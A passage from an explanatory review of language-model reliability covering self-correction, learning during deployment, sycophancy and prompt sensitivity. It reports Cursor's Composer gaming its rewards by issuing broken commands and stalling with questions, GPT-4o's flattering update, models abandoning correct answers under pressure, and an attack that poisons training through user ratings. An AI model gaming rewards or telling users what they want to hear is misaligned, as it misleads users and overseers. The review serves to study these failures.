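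An attempt may become long because it has already gone wrong and the model is trying alternatives, so this finding doesn't prove that thinking for longer makes a model erratic. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Allowing more reasoning therefore seems to help a little, but unusually long reasoning on a particular attempt is a warning sign.

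One experiment by Hägele and colleagues resembles the driving example. They trained small models to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface, then let each model continue from its own steps. Variance made up a growing share of the error as the sequence got longer. Larger models came closer to the right point on average, but variance shrank more slowly with model size. The researchers suggest that variance builds up over a sequence unless something corrects it, though they didn't test this explanation for language models.

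Averaging several answers is one such correction. With o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is impractical when an agent takes actions it can't undo and retry, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

The simplest source of feedback is the model itself. Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. Reviewing its answers can lower a model's accuracy even if it fixes a larger share of the wrong ones than it spoils of the right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If it then spoils one in ten of its right answers and fixes three in ten of its wrong ones, it loses eight and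 gains six, and ends with 78.

A year later, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, as long as the temperature was zero and the request for a review was neutral. Neutral wording plausibly matters because a prompt that implies an error can lead the model to change a correct answer. The study covered four models and six datasets and had no error bars. Both papers tested models that are now old, and their disagreement suggests that the result depended heavily on how the researchers worded the request.

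A model may also be able to recognise an error but fail to do so in its own writing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. In the simplest cases, the text gave 3 as the sum of 1 and 1. Other cases used school mathematics with inserted errors and faulty solutions that language models had written. The measure was

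blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's text).

A model that recovered from 90% of errors in the user's text and 32% of errors in its own would have a blind spot of 64%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

Tsui inserted these errors into text for models that could usually produce the right answer. The results were much less striking for mistakes the models had made themselves. When Tsui showed a model its own mistakes as if they came from a user, it caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The blind spot is real, but it seems to explain only a small part of why models fail to correct their own mistakes. In most cases, the model may have been unable to produce the right answer.

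The likely cause is the fine-tuning examples, which people or models have usually written as finished answers. Tsui counted expressions such as "Wait" and "However" that often introduce a correction. The typical example contained none in five common fine-tuning datasets, but 30 and 170 in two datasets written by reasoning models. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training.

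That trick is less useful in practice, because Tsui knew where the errors were. A user who doesn't know would have to add "Wait" after right answers too, and the model might change some of them to wrong ones. But the trick shows that ordinary models have some ability to correct themselves that they don't normally use. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also reports that even models without reasoning training can recover from errors inserted into their reasoning.

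### Feedback from tests and rewards

Outside evidence avoids the main weakness of self-review, that the same model makes the mistake and looks for it. A failed software test identifies a wrong program however confident the model was in it. In the example with 100 questions, suppose a perfect test flags the 20 wrong answers and the model repairs 30% of them. The score rises to 86, because the right answers are left unchanged. If every new attempt had the same chance of success, the score would reach about 97 after five rounds. Calculators, databases and search engines can provide similar checks. Sinha and colleagues cite Gou and colleagues (2023), who had models use tools to criticise and correct their answers.

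Reinforcement learning can build some of this feedback into the model. The model continues from its own earlier text, including any errors, so training can reward attempts in which it fixes a mistake. As in DAgger, the model practises in situations it reached itself. Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning for this purpose in 2015, and Kumar and colleagues (2024) used it specifically to teach self-correction. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence from DeepSeek-R1's training that models learn to go back and correct errors.

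A verifier's feedback is cruder than an expert's. In DAgger, the expert provides the right move for every situation, while a verifier usually scores only the final answer and may score it wrongly. The model also learns nothing about recovery from this feedback unless at least one attempt recovers from a mistake.

Training on the model's own attempts seems to have supplied much of the feedback that pretraining lacks for problems that are fully stated at the start and have a checkable answer. The best evidence is that the Qwen3 reasoning models kept their accuracy when their history was full of errors, although removing their earlier reasoning may have helped. The 37% calculation is therefore a poor guide to what such models can do on long problems of this kind.

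Reinforcement learning has helped less with tasks that a user explains gradually. It mostly uses complete problems, so a model probably gets little practice at holding back an answer or abandoning an assumption. Developers could also train models on tasks split across several messages, because the final answer is as easy to check as before. Laban and colleagues needed only about three hours of manual work to prepare 100 such tasks.

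Feedback is much harder to provide when work can't be checked quickly. No answer key shows whether a literature review missed the most important study, and the results of business advice may take a year to appear. In work like this, an early error can go unnoticed through every later step, and the user is usually the one who eventually discovers it. Some actions also have consequences that a model can't undo even after it finds the mistake.

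## Does a deployed model learn from its errors?

When a user points out a mistake, a chatbot will often accept the correction and use it for the rest of the conversation. But its weights normally stay the same, so the next person who asks may get the original wrong answer. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. Whatever they learn from its use goes into a later version.

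### What happens to one correction

Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1887, and a user correctly replies that it was 1889. The correction becomes part of the context, the text the model reads before each reply. The correction disappears when the user starts a new conversation, and sometimes earlier, because software often shortens a long conversation by summarising it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a measurement by Zahn and Chana in which such summarising lost 60% of the facts.

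Many products also store notes from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts, which changes the model's input but not its weights. The correction is lost if the software never saves it, if its search misses the note when the bridge comes up again, or if the search also returns an older note with the wrong date. A personal memory helps only the user who made the correction.

The conversation may also become training data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user has opted out. It excludes temporary chats and, by default, the data of business customers. OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ* adds that if a user who has opted out rates an answer, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Even then, the model may not learn the corrected date, because a filter may drop the conversation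 or one mention of 1889 may have little effect against all the web pages that give 1887. If the model does learn the correction, users get it only with the next release.

### How much memory can do

Tablan and colleagues tested a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company. They ran 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, four times each, with models that could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, the model wrote a rule into its memory. When it was told only whether the attempt had succeeded, Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without memory. When it was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. With such corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

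All four rounds used the same tasks, so the memory could contain the solution to the task the model faced. Even so, of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved only 22 at least once with corrections. Having the answer in memory was often not enough; the model also had to search for the rule, find it and apply it during a long conversation.

Memory does have one advantage over training, because a new model can use it after the old one is replaced. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it read Sonnet 5's accumulated notes, and Sonnet 5's rose by almost seven points when it read Mistral Large's.

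### Why developers don't update the weights all the time

A model's weights store all of its knowledge together, so a change that teaches it one fact can damage others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) compares three ways of teaching a model new facts and reports how much each lowered its score on an older set of questions. Training all the weights lowered the score by 89%. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, lowered it by 71%. The third method, which changed only the memory slots that the new facts activated unusually strongly, lowered it by 11% and taught the model just as much. This method requires a model with special memory layers, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding them to pretrained models.

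The size of the loss depends on how far training moves the model. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting closely follows

average of Σ *π*<sub>0</sub> ln(*π*<sub>0</sub>/*π*)

over the prompts of the new task, where *π*<sub>0</sub> is the original model's probability for each answer and *π* is the trained model's. If a model divides its probability equally between two answers and training shifts it to 60% and 40%, the sum is 0.02. A shift to 99% and 1% gives 1.6, about 80 times as much. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than fine-tuning on examples. A likely reason is that it reinforces answers the model already gives, so it doesn't have to move the probabilities as far.

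*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model can avoid forgetting if it is large enough and also trains on text like its pretraining data, which it can generate itself. Most of those experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters. *CLaaS* (2026) cites Luo and colleagues (2025) for the finding that larger language models forget more, so size alone may not prevent forgetting. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes that a model write down lessons from its use, then train on them before it is deployed again.

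Even without forgetting, developers would have to decide which users to believe. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that needs only prompts and ratings. The attacker asks a model to pick between a normal response and one with a false claim or insecure code, and gives a thumbs-up when the model picks the bad one. Training on those ratings can then change what the model tells everyone. Honest users' ratings can also be unreliable because, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, nobody requires users to judge carefully or consistently.

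Each change also makes earlier tests less informative. A safety test applies to the version tested, and a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so later training can change it. The Oxford group describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from satisfied users. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually refuses less, and the original test results no longer apply.

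### Products that learn from live use

Some companies do update their models quickly. One is Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks for regressions and releases the new version. For Tab, which suggests code while a programmer types, Cursor reports that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

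In a comparison between groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and Composer responded 10.3% faster. The gains in quality are small, and the company gives no margins of error.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. The training data originally left out attempts with invalid tool commands, so Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because there was no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor's staff noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

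*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested such a loop without staff to repair it. A very small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, spent each day on 30 tasks in a simulated online shop and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. The table shows its score out of 100 on separate tasks after two weeks, usually from five runs.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
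|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| The user's explicit verdict, read without error | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| The model's own judgement | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| The model's own judgement after hearing the user | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| No learning | 14.2 | 2.2 |

In a year-long test, the models that judged themselves after hearing the user averaged 55 after one week, then lost most of that gain and ended at 5 on average. A model that learned from the true outcome ended at 61.

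Some of the worst failures came from mistaking politeness for success. In a later experiment, a separate model classified the reactions of more realistic simulated users. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night because this model had classified between one and three messages like "thank you for trying" as success. On a customer-service benchmark where customers couldn't see whether the agent had done the job, 80% of the attempts the agent learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

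The shop models mostly learned to complete a purchase at all. They bought something on 19% of the test tasks at the start, and the collapsed models did so on 4%. A large commercial model would not start at such a low rate, so the experiment is better evidence of the danger of wrong signals than of how quickly a modern assistant would get worse.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

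The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believes the ratings probably added to the flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

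Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal used in training, and a model that has learned to win approval should get good ratings.

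User feedback also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, changed ChatGPT's standing instructions on Sunday night, then took about 24 hours, starting Monday, to restore the old version. It has since promised to test models for sycophancy before releasing them and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the measurements look good.

### Learning from approval

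The usual explanation of sycophancy is that post-training rewards agreement. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) traces this explanation to Sharma and colleagues (2023). Suppose users who are wrong about a fact approve of 80% of the answers that agree with them and 60% of the answers that correct them. Training on their ratings will make agreement more likely, even though they approve of most corrections. Developers often replace human raters with preference models, which predict the answer a person would choose but add errors of their own. In tests that isolated habits such as flattery and vagueness, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the models' choices conflicted with those of most people 39.4% of the time.

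Huang and Cai tested 741 saved versions of 30 open models, from early pretraining to release, to find out when the behaviour appears. They showed each version a short moral story and a verdict they had written as if it were the model's own, for example that it was wrong to bake peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The user then disagreed or, in the control, made a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, disagreement raised the rate of changed verdicts by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The effect reached 59 points soon after the developers added instruction examples to the pretraining data, before any training on preferences.

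Most of the models already gave way to the user before post-training. Post-training changed how much they gave way by a median of 11 points, up in some models and down in others. Training on approval therefore can't be the only cause of sycophancy, although it may still have strengthened it in GPT-4o. Post-training had a clearer influence on which questions a model gave way on. Two models built from the same base could have similar averages but give way on different questions.

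Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, suggest another origin of sycophancy, which is that models give too much weight to claims in the prompt, whoever makes them. They tested four frontier models on multiple-choice questions. A false claim changed answers more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert or another credible source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if they were simply seeking the user's approval.

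A user's correction works only if the model gives it weight. Claude Opus 5 was less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5 but also much harder to correct. When the user suggested a different answer, Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time. Opus 5 did so only 27% of the time, even though half of these suggestions were right and would have corrected an error.

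### What pressure tests measure

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions that rested on a false premise, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and another 100 that rested on a stereotype. They counted a conversation as a collapse once the model being tested asserted the user's view as a general truth.

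| Model | False premise, by turn 5 | False premise, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

For each model, the false-premise figures include two to eight questions on which the model didn't give the correct position at the start. Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, and agreed with a human on 88% of a sample.

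The collapse rates can only rise with conversation length, because one collapse ends the conversation. A model with a constant 5% chance of giving way at each turn would collapse in 23% of conversations by turn 5 and 72% by turn 25, which is close to GPT-5.6 Terra's results on false premises. The rise is therefore weak evidence that a model becomes more likely to give way as pressure continues, but someone who argues for long enough will probably get the wrong answer. For models whose reasoning they could read, Tang and colleagues found that it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with the user even though its reasoning described agreement as a lie.

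Shorter tests usually report a flip rate, the share of answers that change after the user objects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) examined what this rate does not show, using about 760,000 replayed conversations with 11 commercial models. Each conversation had a control without the objection, which matters because models also change their answers when simply asked again. In one arithmetic setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about a quarter of the time.

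The type of objection changed the ranking of the models almost completely. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed moral verdicts by 38 points, while mild doubt raised it by five. For Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the doubt 22. On arithmetic, where a right answer exists, one model recalculated and corrected itself while another abandoned right answers without recalculating, but a rate of changed answers doesn't distinguish between the two.

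The effects of pushback were also about 40 points larger on moral questions where a model's answers already varied between runs. But the most easily swayed models also abandoned some verdicts they had reached in every earlier run.

### Repeated errors and varying answers

Fixed weights explain why an error returns after a user has corrected it, and why a model repeats medical advice that later research has overturned. Sampling causes most of the variation between answers to the same prompt. If a model divides its probability between 1887 and 1889 when asked for a date, sampling can produce either answer. Because the weights are fixed, that split will persist until the next version, however many users report the correct date.

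Frequent updates can make answers less consistent. With an update every five hours, a programmer could use four or five versions of Composer in one day. Less frequent version changes confused users of GPT-4 in 2023. Kongsilp's runs also diverged, although they started from the same model. Among those that learned from the user's explicit verdict, three ended between 54 and 61 and two between 14 and 19. These runs learned only from successes, and each had at most seven, so chance probably had a large influence.

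Stored memory can also make answers differ between users. Two people may ask the same model about the bridge in identical words and get different dates because the software has added a different note to each prompt.

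## How much do wording, typos and layout change the answer?

Two people can get different answers from the same model because one of them makes typos. Prompt sensitivity is how much answers or scores change between prompts that ask for the same thing. Published figures range from one or two percentage points to more than 80, partly because researchers have changed the prompts in different ways and scored the answers differently.

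### Changes that keep the task the same

Suppose the original question is "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long is the journey?" The right answer is 2 hours 35 minutes.

| Change | New version | Right answer | Fair test of sensitivity to wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | "QUESTION:" on its own line above the same text | Same | Yes |
| Typos | "A trian leaves at 14:10 and arives at 16:45. How long is the journy?" | Same | Yes |
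| Tone | The same text with "please" or an insult at the end | Same | Yes |
| Paraphrase | "How long does a train take if it departs at 14:10 and gets in at 16:45?" | Same | Yes |
| Irrelevant sentence | "The buffet car is closed" before the same text | Same | Only of the ability to ignore irrelevant text |
| Typo in a number | "leaves at 14:01" | 2 hours 44 minutes | No |
| Vagueness | "leaves at roughly 14:10" | About 2 hours 35 minutes | No |
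| Missing fact | No departure time | A request for the departure time | No |
| User's opinion | "I'm sure it's 3 hours 35 minutes" after the same text | Same | No, it tests sycophancy |

Prompts written to be equivalent may not be. For the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) checked a public collection of prompts by hand and removed the faulty ones. In one, the model had to say what kind of answer the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" called for. The expected response was "other location", a category name that the prompt never mentioned. Such prompts make models look more sensitive to wording than they are, because every model fails on them.

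Some large tests mix fair and unfair changes. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, had a language model rewrite 12,000 instructions as paraphrases, in other registers (such as legal or casual English), with typos, with long unrelated background, and with added vagueness. Ten rewrites of each instruction plus the original made 132,000 prompts. A second model answered them, and a third scored every answer from 1 to 100. Instructions with lower average scores also varied more between versions:

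average score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation.

A standard deviation of 5 therefore corresponds to an average of about 88, and a standard deviation of 20 to an average of about 72. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but part of it is simple arithmetic. If ten versions score 95 and one scores 40, the low score reduces the average from 95 to 90 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 16. The study also scored only one answer per prompt, so the spread includes any random variation in the answers and in the judge's scores.

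In medicine, it is harder to tell whether a change is neutral. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) describes patient cases in which researchers changed the patient's gender or the style or format of the text. People and models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed further resources. The human answers are a useful check, because if clinicians also change their decision, the new version may have changed the case. According to the paper, some versions may hide or downplay clinical information. Changing the patient's gender can also make some illnesses more or less likely.

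*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became less accurate when the prompt contained someone else's opinion in an assertive tone, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku became less accurate when patient data were incomplete. These findings concern added and missing information, not rewording.

### The 76-point gap

The best-known figure for prompt sensitivity comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, models from 2022 and 2023, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five solved examples, and a new case in the same layout. Between prompts, they changed only the layout, which included spaces, line breaks, capital letters, punctuation after labels such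 as "Passage", and numbering of options.

A program called FormatSpread measures the gap in performance between the best and worst prompt layouts for each task. Testing every layout on every example would take too much computation, so the program tries each layout on small batches of examples. It uses half its tests on layouts that look likely to be the best and half on those that look likely to be the worst.

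For LLaMA-2-13B, the spread reached 76 percentage points. In a task with four possible labels, removing just the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. If the four labels were about equally common, random guessing would score 25%, so the layout with colons probably pushed the model towards particular wrong labels. In another task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

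Most tasks showed much less sensitivity. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread between the best and worst scores was 7.5 points. Some of that could be chance. If a model had an independent 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly under every layout, its best and worst scores across ten layouts would still differ by about five points on average. Sclar and colleagues used the same questions for every layout, which should reduce this noise, but chance is still a reason to be cautious about a spread of a few points.

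The maximum also depends on how many layouts the researchers try. When they searched 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. LLaMA-2-70B, with one solved example in the prompt, had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6, which is higher than the 76-point figure.

There was no simple rule for choosing a good layout. When a layout was changed slightly twice in a row, accuracy kept rising or kept falling in about a third of cases, as often as it would if the three scores were in random order. This suggests that small changes didn't lead steadily towards better layouts. A good layout for one model could also be a bad one for another. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed in accuracy by at least two points in one layout, a different layout reversed their order by at least two points 14% of the time.

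### Layout in newer models

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested more recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models. This single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed. Eliav generated facts about 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training. Eliav presented the same facts as plain text, prose, tables or Markdown, which marks headings and lists with simple symbols. The models answered questions about documents of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens.

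The models recalled nearly everything in inputs of up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, whatever the layout. Beyond that, accuracy fell sharply and layout began to matter. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy was 48 points higher with its best layout than with its worst. No layout was best for every model, and the best layout for one model and length could be the worst for another combination.

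This suggests that layout matters most when a model is near the limit of what it can handle. Length may explain part of the effect, since the other layouts needed 22% to 37% more tokens than plain text for the same facts. The models never invented an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about facts that weren't in the document. Near their limits, they instead refused to answer in 79% to 90% of cases.

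In a second experiment, the prompt contained between 10 and 160 rules for the response, such as required words and a fixed number of paragraphs. Once there were 80 rules, no model followed all of them in any layout. With 160 rules, moving them between the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's message affected four of the five models at least as much as changing the layout did. The system prompt worked better for two models and worse for two others.

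### Adding one word

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, made a smaller change, adding a single word to the end of each of 900 questions on school science, arithmetic and academic subjects. The word could be polite ("please"), random ("banana") or abusive at one of three levels. The models had to answer with a single token in the main test and gave free-form answers in a repeat. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

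| Model | One token: original | One token: random word | One token: strongly abusive word | Free-form: original | Free-form: random word | Free-form: strongly abusive word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 60.3 | 62.0 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 45.9 | 46.9 | 79.4 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4 | 15.7 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0 | 19.5 | 22.1 | 30.8 | 30.4 | 29.1 |
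| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9 | 30.4 | 30.8 | 38.2 | 34.3 | 37.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11.1 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 28.7 | 25.1 | 26.1 | 39.1 | 38.3 | 38.9 |

When models answered with one token, strongly abusive words reduced accuracy by 2.7 percentage points for GPT-5-nano (a relative loss of 4.21%) and 8.8 points for Gemma-2-2B (a relative loss of 36.14%).

In Shimgekar and colleagues' tests of seven models, a random word lowered accuracy more than a strongly abusive one in every model except Gemma-2-2B. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from an unexpected word just before the answer, whatever its tone. They emphasise abuse, though, because accuracy fell as the words became more abusive in four of the models. Polite words such as "please" lowered accuracy in five models, and the small gains in the other two were not statistically significant.

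With free-form answers, only four of the 35 comparisons with the original prompts were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. All four were losses, the largest under five points. Most of the effect in the main test therefore depended on forcing the model to answer in one token, which people rarely do in ordinary use. The effect matters more in automated systems that ask a model for a single label or number.

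The effect also depended on where the word appeared. With one-token answers, a strongly abusive word reduced Gemini's accuracy by 20.5% at the end of the question but only 1.8% in the middle. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by 9% with the word at the end and 20% with it at the beginning.

### Is the scoring to blame?

A model can give the same answer to two prompts and still get different scores. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. They criticise two common scoring methods:

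- Rigid matching compares the model's text with a stored answer. If the stored answer is "Canberra", a program may accept "Canberra" but reject "The capital is Canberra".
- Probability scoring never lets the model write an answer. The software compares the probabilities of the possible answers, such as the letters A to D, and records the most likely one.

Probability scoring can go wrong when a model wouldn't normally begin its answer with a letter. Suppose the right option is B, and the model gives 97% to "The", 2% to "C" and 1% to "B" as its first token. The software compares only the letters and records C, although the model might have gone on to write "The answer is B". A layout that makes the model more likely to begin with a letter could then raise its score without changing the answer it would write out.

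To test this, Hua and colleagues gave seven models from 2024 and early 2025 the questions from six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers by the usual methods and also by asking Gemini 2.0 Flash whether each one meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the school science test, Gemma-2-9B's score ranged from 25% to 90% with probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper puts the range with the judge at 17 points. Twelve scores with so small a standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5 points, so it probably means 1.7.)

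The ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge also became steadier. The average correlation between the rankings from any two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On mathematics problems, where the ordinary scoring program could already recognise equivalent expressions, the rankings were equally stable with both methods. This is good evidence for the argument, because it shows that a careful program can remove the problem without a language model as judge. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge.

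The older and newer experiments fit this explanation. Sclar and colleagues used both of the criticised methods. When they rigidly matched the beginning of the answer, 24% of single layout changes moved accuracy by at least five points, compared with 11% when they used probability scoring. Shimgekar and colleagues also found smaller effects when the models could answer freely.

Sadrieh objects that probability scoring can also hide sensitivity. An answer counts as correct as long as the right option stays slightly more probable than the others, even if the text the model would write changes a great deal. A model that looks steady in the test could therefore be erratic in use. Both criticisms can be true because the method ignores what the model writes, so it can record changes a reader would never see and miss changes a reader would notice.

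### Small averages and many changed answers

Rewording changes some averages very little, even in realistic conversations. In the dialogue study described earlier, Zhu and Yuan rewrote 50 of their standing rules in three ways each and measured how often three models still followed the rule and completed the user's request.

| Model | Original wording | Lowest score among the rewrites | Highest score among the rewrites |
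|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 88.8% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 59.2% | 63.6% |

The paper reports a largest change of 3.6 points, but in its own figures the largest difference is 2.8 points between the original wording and a rewrite, and 4.4 points between two rewrites. The models' ranking stayed the same. With only 50 rules, chance could produce differences of this size.

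These averages don't show how many individual answers changed. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with one wording. With another, it gets 12 of those 80 wrong but 10 of the other 20 right. Its score falls only from 80 to 78, but 22 answers have switched between right and wrong. A researcher comparing models may not care, but for a user who asks one of those 22 questions, the wording determines whether the answer is right.

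Hua and colleagues' own data contain many such changes. For each benchmark, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The table shows how often the model got a question right with some templates and wrong with others.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | GPT-4.1-mini | 12% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma-2-9B | 14% |
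| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2-9B | 20% |
| MATH (competition problems) | GPT-4.1-mini | 32% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | Gemma-2-9B | 48% |

Overall, 27% of the questions had mixed results. Hua and colleagues emphasise the other 73% as evidence that the templates had little effect. That is reasonable for average scores, but it is hard to call a model insensitive to wording when whether it answers correctly depends on the wording for a quarter of the questions. Rigid answer matching can't explain these changes, because people judged the answers.

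The figures could overstate or understate the effect of wording. With two wordings instead of 12, fewer questions would have mixed results. The researchers used greedy decoding but didn't repeat the same prompt, so ordinary variation between runs could explain some changes, especially for GPT-4.1-mini, which runs on a company's servers. The figures also exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. This may partly explain the low figure for SimpleQA, whose questions are hard enough that a small model probably gets many of them wrong in every wording.

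Sadrieh measured how much of this variation an average hides, using

hidden share = 1 − (gap between the best and worst wording on average / average gap on individual questions).

In the example with 100 questions, the two wordings differ by 2 points in average score but by 22 points when compared question by question, so the hidden share is 1 − 2/22, or 91%. If one wording did at least as well as the other on every question, the hidden share would be zero.

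Sadrieh fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in several ways and tested them on 11 sets of questions with 5 to 15 prompts each. The hidden share averaged 54%. It averaged more than 70% on four of the question sets, but only 15% on a sentence-completion test where a few prompts worked badly for nearly every question. The main score measured word overlap with a reference answer, so it may have penalised correct answers that used different words. Even so, the result supports the conclusion from Hua and colleagues' data that much of the variation comes from particular combinations of wording and question, so choosing the prompt with the best average would not remove it.

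### Model size, reasoning and answer format

Larger models aren't always less sensitive to how a prompt is written. Sadrieh cites Cao and colleagues (2024), who found that the standard deviation of scores between prompts rose from 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat to 15.6 for the 70-billion one, although the larger model scored better on average. The larger model's worst prompt scored 9.38%, about 45 points below its best. By contrast, Eliav cites He and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 was less sensitive to layout than GPT-3.5, but still affected by it.

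The results with one added word are also mixed. Gemma-2-2B lost the largest share of its accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost a larger share than two much smaller open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because it was only 11% to begin with. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, which included models from 2026, still differed widely in how well they coped with paraphrases.

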